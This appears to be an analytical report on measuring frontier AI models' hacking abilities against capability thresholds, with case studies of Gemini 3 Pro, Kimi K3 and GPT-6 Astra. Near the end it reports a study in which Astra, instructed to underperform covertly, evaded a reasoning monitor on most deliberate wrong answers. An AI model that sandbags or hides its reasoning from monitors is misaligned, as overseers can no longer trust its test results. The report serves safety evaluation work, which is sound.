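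Item response theory also corrects for the fact that odds calculated from average scores can understate a model's gains on individual tasks. If a model solves one task 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, its average is 50%. If its odds then rise ninefold on both tasks, it will solve them 50% and 99% of the time, an average of about 74%, but the odds calculated from the average rise only from 1 to 2.9. Astra's gains in odds over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 times on different suites, were calculated from averages, so its gains on individual tasks may have been larger.

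*CWE-bench* (2026) fits the Rasch model to results from eleven agents that each attempted 250 defensive security tasks four times. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra form the top group, and their intervals overlap. On the task of median difficulty, the top group has a predicted 77% chance of success, the middle group 61% and the lowest group 42%. Since every agent attempted every task equally often, the model ranks the agents in the same order as pass@1 does. It also places each task on the same scale as the agents. Sixty-six tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) lie above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should solve each of them less than half the time.

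This is closer to what a developer needs than a percentage, because it shows how much of the suite a model cannot yet solve reliably. But the tasks are defensive, and no developer's threshold corresponds to the 66 hardest.

More complex versions give each task a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that a task with zero discrimination provides no information about ability. *SecProbe* (2026) uses such a version to pick the security tasks that would reveal the most about an agent, given the agent's results so far. *SecProbe* starts with 20 tasks and compares its estimates after 100 and 200 tasks with those from the full pool.

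An ability estimate still reflects the test conditions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that "ability" can include the effects of a good scaffold or better tools, and "difficulty" can include the effects of strict grading or a task that can't be completed. The scale also has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

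Researchers can give a latent ability scale meaningful units by linking it to human time. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites a finding that estimated task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. *BRIDGE* anchors its difficulty scale to human times and can then predict how long a task would take a person from how well models do on it. This combines the advantages of both scales but brings back the uncertainty in the human times.

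Hacking ability may also not be a single quantity. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes versions of item response theory with several dimensions of ability, but these need more data. Epoch AI's index combines fifteen or so benchmarks into one number, and most of them test whether a model can build exploits. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to both find flaws and build exploits, so a model could rise on the index without getting much closer to meeting the first requirement.

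### The Kimi K3 assessment

The simplest way to give a score meaning is to test a familiar model under the same conditions. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models, did this for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July, shortly before the planned release of the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

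| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The precise ExploitBench scores come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored lower than Kimi K3 on both tests. It reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives its ExploitBench score as 24.4%.

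The institutes also placed the models on an ability scale based on item response theory, where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider 95% confidence interval than the others because it comes only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks, all about building exploits. The interval doesn't account for how Kimi K3 might do on skills that ExploitBench doesn't test.

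Success rates estimated from the published counts are uncertain. Zero full exploits in 41 tasks gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 9%. One completed attack in ten gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%, and seven in ten gives 35% to 93%. The last two intervals overlap, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as success. Based on ExploitBench scores, which include partial credit, the leading models' odds are nearly seven times Kimi K3's. If only full exploits count, the odds ratio is at least about ten, taking Kimi K3's rate at the top of its interval, and has no upper limit.

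A model that is clearly weaker than another on the tested tasks may still be above a capability threshold, because the stronger model may be far above it. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, but it completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, given initial access.

### Lags in months

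Testers often express a gap as a lag, the time since a model of similar ability came out. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so Kimi K3's lag on this range is about five months.

A model's lag can vary considerably from test to test. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier, while on The Last Ones it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities, which include much more than hacking, were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

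CAISI (2026) also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across five domains, including cyber, and its results show why a narrow confidence interval can mislead. On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 (95% intervals). CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. If the frontier rose by those 460 points in eight months, 28 points correspond to only about half a month.

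The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, the model matched systems about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which protects against picking ones that favour a particular conclusion. But for a hacking threshold, even a well-chosen average over five domains is less relevant than the cyber results alone. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was five months.

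A model's margin below a fixed capability threshold can shrink even when its lag behind the leading model stays constant. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Kimi model released in October with an Anthropic model from June, using three new and better-defended ranges. AISI concludes that open-weight models have become more capable while their lag has broadly held. A model that stays four months behind an improving leader approaches the threshold as fast as the leader's ability grows. Neither the Kimi model nor the Anthropic model completed AISI's hardest range, so the results there can't show which is closer to succeeding.

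### Turning a gap into months

If horizons grow exponentially, a developer can convert the gap between a model and some target horizon into time:

months = doubling time × log₂(gap)

Here the gap is the target horizon divided by the model's current one. In an invented example, a developer decides that a model would reach the threshold at an 80% horizon of 16 hours, and its current model has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The gap is fourfold, or two doublings. Two doublings would take 9.4 months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, or 16 months at its earlier estimate of 8 months.

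The developer won't know the gap exactly. If it could be anywhere from twofold to eightfold, the range is much wider:

| Gap | 4.7-month doubling time | 8-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 9.4 months | 16 months |
| 8 times | 14.1 months | 24 months |

A twofold error in the estimated gap shifts the estimated time to the threshold by one doubling time, whatever the size of the gap. An error in the doubling time matters more as the gap grows. Using 8 months instead of 4.7 adds 3.3 months for a twofold gap and almost 10 for an eightfold one. A developer close to its threshold should therefore work hardest on measuring the gap, while one far from it also needs to estimate the doubling time well.

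The formula has already overestimated the time between two real models. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes to an 80% horizon of 8 hours is a 30-fold increase, which should take about 23 months at a 4.7-month doubling time. Mythos Preview, which never failed a task that long, came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time, which explains part of the difference. But even if the strongest model then had four times its horizon, the formula would have given nearly 14 months.

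Epoch AI's index shows a similar jump, with Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). In the invented example, a model 7 months ahead of trend would use up most of the 9.4 months at once, and one 13 months ahead would already have passed the threshold. Because developers release models in discrete steps, a smooth curve can be right on average and still give very little warning about the next model.

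### No agreed place for the thresholds

The example uses an invented 16-hour target because the thresholds have no agreed position in human time, on any ability scale, or relative to a reference model. The AI Security Institute says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

A developer could try to place its threshold on a human-time scale by measuring how long experts take on tasks that represent the threshold. For OpenAI's Critical level, those tasks would include finding unknown flaws in hardened systems, which might take an expert months. An expert who never finds a flaw has no completion time. The longest tasks in the current suites take 7 to 12 hours, so the curves would have to extend far beyond the data.

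Item response theory has a similar problem with tasks that no AI model has solved. The Rasch model fits the failures better the harder such a task is assumed to be, so the results set no upper limit on its difficulty. Testers can get a finite estimate by adding a prior or human completion times, but the threshold's position then depends on those assumptions.

Comparing a model with a reference model can at best show that it has reached a threshold, not that it falls short. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level, so a model that matched Astra on all the relevant tests would presumably have reached it too. A weaker model might be on either side of the threshold, because nobody knows how far above the threshold Astra is.

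## From an uncertain score to a decision

Although the thresholds have no agreed place on any scale, a developer has to decide before each release which safeguards a model needs. The developer can miss a model that has reached the threshold or restrict one that hasn't. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but for a given amount of evidence, a rule that makes one rarer makes the other more common.

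### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold, a lower mark that a model should reach before the capability threshold. An earlier version of its framework defined the term using a set of "early warning evaluations". A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the capability threshold before the company runs those tests again. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

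Under its current framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind can also use expert assessments and other information in its alert thresholds. This lets it use evidence that scores don't capture, but outsiders can't check whether a model has reached a threshold that depends partly on judgement.

The company makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It assesses a later version only if the model has improved enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. The buffer therefore has to cover any improvement between assessments as well as errors in measurement. On a scale where equal distances are equal ratios, such as the logarithm of the time horizon,

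buffer = growth before the next assessment + allowance for measurement error

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a horizon of 16 hours and assesses its models every six months, and its horizon estimates could be off by a factor of two. If horizons double every 4.7 months, six months of growth is about 1.3 doublings, and the measurement error adds one more. The alert threshold should then be about 2.3 doublings below 16 hours, at 3.3 hours. To allow for a model that arrives seven months ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did by Epoch AI's estimate, the developer would have to lower the alert threshold to about 1.2 hours.

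An alert threshold that low gives plenty of warning, but many models will reach it long before they are dangerous.

### Moving the alert threshold

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the capability threshold and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the capability threshold, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". This would normally mean raising it, since the model has already reached the old one. The framework also allows a change when rapid progress makes the buffer too small, which would normally mean lowering the alert threshold.

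The framework's reason for raising the alert threshold is to keep the buffer "appropriate". An alert is only useful if it separates models that need a closer look from those that don't, and it can't do that if every new model passes the threshold. Raising the alert threshold makes the alert useful again and leaves the capability threshold unchanged.

One objection is that the company can raise the alert threshold whenever a model reaches it. The company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is still far from the capability threshold, using the same noisy evidence that made a buffer necessary. If a weak scaffold leads testers to underestimate a model, they may raise the alert threshold because of that error, and the next model will then have a smaller buffer than anyone realises.

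Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar case in another domain. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, did not reach it under an updated framework, even though it scored significantly higher on one biology benchmark and about the same on another. Google kept safeguards in place as a precaution and explains that the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, since a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. But a reader who saw only the two verdicts might think the newer model was less capable.

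A developer could answer much of the objection by publishing the old and new marks, explaining why it changed them, and making any change before it tests the next model.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's hacking ability in November 2025 with two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The older set has 50 challenges, each testing a single skill, and Google focused on the 12 hard ones. It expected these to become too easy for models and had commissioned a newer set, in which a model must complete several stages of an attack in sequence.

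| | Older hard challenges | Newer end-to-end challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Exact 95% interval | 62% to 99.8% | 0% to 25% |

Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, Google's cyber capability threshold, but had not reached the level itself.

The intervals treat the challenges as random samples of two kinds of task and account only for chance in which challenges were selected. They don't show how reliable the model is, because Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the challenge, and reports 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 75 attempts, a model that succeeds 4% of the time has a 95% chance of solving a challenge at least once. Gemini 3 Pro might therefore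 have solved the eleven challenges on most attempts or on only a few.

The same rule makes the failures more informative. If Google also made 75 attempts at each end-to-end challenge, the model's success rate on any one of them is probably below 4%. But these attempts cover only 13 challenges, so the model might still succeed on up to a quarter of others like them.

The model used unintended shortcuts in two of its eleven successes. Google's experts read the records, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved to be cautious. If both had counted as failures, the score would be 9 of 12, with an interval from 43% to 95%. Checking only for the flag would have missed the shortcuts, while rejecting every solution that used one would have understated the model's ability.

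The rise from 6 to 11 is also hard to interpret because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and additional tools, including web search. Google warns against a strict comparison with earlier models. It had made 100 attempts per challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the number of attempts doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better than that model.

Readers also can't tell whether the alert threshold stayed the same, because Google hasn't published a score for it. Google says that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for this level, yet it also says that solving 11 hard challenges "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold". Google may have raised the threshold in between, or the second statement may only describe where the new model stands.

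### From the scores to Google's verdict

Google writes that the end-to-end results, which it calls preliminary, "confirm" that Gemini 3 Pro is below the capability threshold. The 13 failures are good evidence that the model could not reliably run a whole attack by itself. But the threshold is about how much a model helps attackers, and a model can help a lot without finishing an attack.

For its own analysis of the threat, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked one or two experts per case to estimate the cost of each phase and how much of it AI might automate. Suppose an attack costs $700,000, spread evenly over the seven phases. A model that does three phases for almost nothing cuts the cost by about 43%, even if it fails the other four and scores zero on every end-to-end test.

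By this reasoning, the 11 hard challenges bear directly on the threshold, because they test skills that Google considers bottlenecks in real attacks. The verdict therefore depends on the judgement of Google's cybersecurity experts, who reviewed the results and concluded that the savings were too small to cause severe additional harm. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had difficulty with hard ones. Google doesn't publish an estimate of the savings or say how large they would have to be to reach the threshold.

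Google had a third option, which was to say that it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a level and apply safeguards as though it had. It did this at first for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's biological and chemical risks, then ruled the level out after further analysis. For Gemini 3 Pro's hacking ability, Google considered the evidence strong enough from the start to rule the level out, but it deployed some safeguards anyway.

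### Later Gemini models

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the capability level. At least four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, have now set off an alert for this level without Google concluding that they had reached it. An alert that every leading model sets off no longer helps to choose which ones to examine, so the decision depends on the closer assessment that follows.

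Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers that assessment at greater length. It has about seven pages on cybersecurity, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, with separate parts on how testers drew out the model's abilities and on independent testing. It also evaluates the safeguards, including how much cyber misuse they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals).

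The margin between a model's score and the threshold matters less if an evaluation shows that the safeguards would be adequate even for a model above the threshold, because wrongly judging the model to be below it would then do less harm. If the safeguards are weak, the developer relies entirely on having measured the model's ability correctly.

Google is also releasing models faster than a six-monthly assessment would allow for. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described Google's approach to that model on 13 October. Fifteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. If Google assesses each new model, short release intervals leave less time for capabilities to grow between assessments. But the first model's margin has to be large enough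 to cover the second model's improvement if Google applies the first result to both.

### Two burdens of proof

Evaluators who report "we found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold" are treating the model as safe until tests show otherwise. The similar-sounding "we found evidence that it did not" reverses the burden of proof, because evaluators then treat the model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

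Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving 10% of end-to-end attacks of a certain kind, and it has 13 such tasks. Under the first rule, it would conclude that a model had crossed the threshold only if a true rate of 10% were unlikely to produce the results. At the usual 5% significance level, the model would have to solve at least four tasks. A model that can solve 25% of such attacks, two and a half times the threshold, would solve fewer than four tasks 58% of the time, and the developer would then clear it.

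Under the second rule, the developer could never clear a model with this suite. Even if the model solved none of the 13 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its solve rate would be 21%. This is slightly lower than the 25% in the table because it is a one-sided limit. By the rule for runs of failures, the developer would need 29 independent tasks with no success to show that the rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

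If tasks come in related groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, that doubles the 29 tasks to 58.

A strict rule also stops many safe models. A model with a true solve rate of 2% is well below the 10% limit, but it would solve none of the 29 tasks only 56% of the time. Allowing one success raises its chance of passing to 77%, but the developer then needs 46 tasks to make the same claim.

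### Allowing for growth

If the model or its scaffold will improve before the next assessment, the solve rate has to be far enough below 10% now to stay below it later. On the suites that allow a comparison, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were 1.7 to 5.8 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a rough idea of how much a new generation can add.

| Growth in the odds before the next assessment | Highest acceptable solve rate now | Tasks needed with no success |
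|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 29 |
| 1.7 times | 6.1% | 48 |
| 3 times | 3.6% | 83 |
| 5.8 times | 1.9% | 158 |

No suite of long attacks described so far has close to 158 tasks. Google's newer set has 13, and Irregular's CyScenarioBench has 10. A developer that wants statistical proof of a comfortable margin would have to build many more tasks, assess its models more often, or use easier tasks, because failing an easier task implies a larger margin.

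### Choosing between the two

The choice of rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost C and missing a dangerous model costs L. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worth applying when

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict a model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 5%. This favours the second rule for severe harms. Acting when one "cannot rule out" a capability level is a version of that rule, but neither Google nor OpenAI attaches a probability to those words, so two developers could follow the same policy and act at very different probabilities.

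Unnecessary safeguards can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow down or block some of it, including work by defenders trying to find and fix flaws, so the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to weigh the benefits to defenders. Those benefits are a good reason to choose different safeguards or give trusted users more access, but they don't affect whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A developer that confuses the two questions might understate a model's capability because the model is useful to defenders.

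Small scoring conventions can also shift the burden of proof. The OpenAI system card reports that Astra correctly answered 63% of the questions on one of OpenAI's biology tests, below the 80% at which OpenAI thinks a model may have reached its High level. Astra refused many of the questions. Its score rises to 86% if testers leave out the refusals and to 90% if they count every refusal as correct. OpenAI uses the 90% figure, a cautious choice because it reflects the highest ability consistent with the results.

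A model's failures are also weaker evidence of inability if it can sandbag, or fail on purpose, without testers noticing. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. But a developer that relies on failures as evidence needs some reason to think the model was trying, and the monitor no longer provides much.

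### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI applied the stricter burden of proof to Astra and acted before reaching a verdict. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

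On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical after gathering more evidence. The first announcement had already changed how OpenAI handled the model, so waiting for a firmer conclusion was less risky than it would have been if safeguards had depended on that conclusion.

OpenAI based its verdict on both benchmarks and expert-led tests but doesn't say how much weight it gave to each. Readers can get some idea by comparing the results with the first condition for Critical, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

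| Test | Astra's result | How it differs from the first condition |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Known flaws |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | Known flaws |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 targets | Mostly unknown flaws, but in single layers of larger defences |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges | Real systems, but no success against fully hardened ones |
| Expert-led tests | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Few targets |

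Sandbox Bench is the automated test closest to the condition. OpenAI built it around software similar to what it uses to contain its own models, and the software's developers knew about only one of the flaws in it. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets and Sol against one. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.004 by Fisher's exact test). Astra defeated four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), but only five of fourteen file parsers and one of three proxies that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI notes that its real systems have further layers of protection around these components, so a success on this test doesn't amount to breaking into a hardened system.

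Only the expert-led tests involved successful attacks on hardened systems, so the designation must be based largely on them. The benchmarks could show that Astra was much better than Sol, but no benchmark score would have established that Astra met the written condition.

OpenAI designed the expert-led tests to measure what Astra could do alone. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and some common tools. OpenAI's experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. They also noticed that the browser version Astra first broke into lacked some defences. An automated grader might have missed this.

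The weakness of these tests is that there are only two of them. If we treat the browser and the operating system as random picks from all hardened systems, two successes out of two are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. OpenAI says that its targets "included" these two, but not how many others there were or how Astra did on them. Its accounts also differ on one detail, the number of flaws used to take over the operating system. The September announcement says that Astra combined several, while the system card says that the finished attack used one.

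Irregular's results are mixed. The model broke into widely used databases, phones and browsers, which supports the word "many" in the condition. But in the browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which confines an attack to part of the system.

OpenAI was right to give its own successes more weight than Irregular's failures, because one genuine success proves that a model can do something even if it fails in other tests. Treating the model as Critical was also the safer reading of "many", given the harm that a missed threshold crossing could cause.

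### Counting alarms

The simplest way for a developer to combine several tests is to set a cutoff for each and count how many a model passes. OpenAI publishes cutoffs for biology but not for hacking. Astra passed three of the four cutoffs for the High level and none of the four for Critical, and OpenAI treated it as High but not Critical.

The number of passes that should count as an alarm depends on how often the tests are wrong. Suppose four independent tests each have a 60% chance of detecting a model that has crossed the threshold and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging one that has not.

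| Rule | Detects a real crossing | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four tests | 97% | 19% |
| At least three of four tests | 48% | 0.05% |

The first rule suits a "cannot rule out" policy, and the second suits a developer that wants proof that the model has crossed the threshold. Neither rule weights the tests by relevance. On hacking, counting tests would have given ExploitBench the same weight as the browser attack, even though ExploitBench has known flaws and may be contaminated.

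### Expert judgement

Most developers rely on experts to weigh the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as making "evidence-based threshold determinations", and both Google and OpenAI have specialists review scores, records of attempts and outside reports before deciding. Experts can account for things that no formula anticipates, such as Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts or the browser version that lacked some defences.

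But if the experts don't write down how they weighted the evidence, nobody outside can reproduce their judgement, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they reached their conclusion before or after weighing the evidence. They may also double-count. Five poor scores look like five separate reasons to think a model is weak, even if the same bad scaffold caused all of them.

### Bayesian networks

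A Bayesian network makes the weighing explicit. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact, arrows show which facts influence others, and each influence has a probability. One node might represent whether the model has crossed the threshold, another whether the scaffold is good enough, and others the test results that depend on both. When the test results are entered, software updates the probabilities of the other nodes.

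In this invented example, a developer initially puts the probability that its model has crossed the threshold at 30% and the probability that its scaffold is good at 70%. A model that has crossed the threshold fails each test 20% of the time with a good scaffold and 80% of the time with a poor one. A model that hasn't crossed it fails each test 95% of the time with either scaffold. The developer's model then fails five tests.

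If each test had its own independently built scaffold, a model that had crossed would fail any one of them with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. It would fail all five with probability 0.38⁵, or 0.8%, and the probability that the model has crossed would fall from 30% to 0.4%. If all five tests share one scaffold, the chance of failing all five is

0.7 × 0.2⁵ + 0.3 × 0.8⁵

which is about 10%, nearly all of it from the case in which the scaffold is poor. The probability that the model has crossed then falls only to about 5%, twelve times as high as in the first case.

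The calculation also helps to decide what to test next. Two failures with independently built scaffolds would lower the probability to 6.4%. Four failures with a shared scaffold would be needed to reach about the same level (6.1%). A developer in this position would learn more from one test with a new scaffold than from several with the old one.

The answer is only as reliable as the probabilities entered, and experts have to supply most of those. If the starting probability of a crossing were 60% instead of 30%, the five failures with a shared scaffold would leave it at 16%. That difference is large when a decision may depend on whether the final figure exceeds 5%. Unlike an unwritten judgement, the network lets someone who disagrees see which number to dispute and how much it matters. A developer could use both methods, with experts judging what each result means and the network calculating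 the combined effect on the probability.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes an explicit commitment to a safety margin. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must always assess.

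Signatories to the Code commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a margin that suits the risk and allows for uncertainty about its sources, the assessment, and the safeguards. The Code's examples include improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and people getting around the safeguards.

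The first two examples are the growth and measurement error that an alert threshold has to cover. The Code gives no figure for either and no confidence level, so a developer can comply by judging the margin rather than calculating it. The requirement that tiers be measurable may be harder to meet, because a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" is measurable only once someone specifies how many systems, how hardened they are, and how often the model has to succeed.
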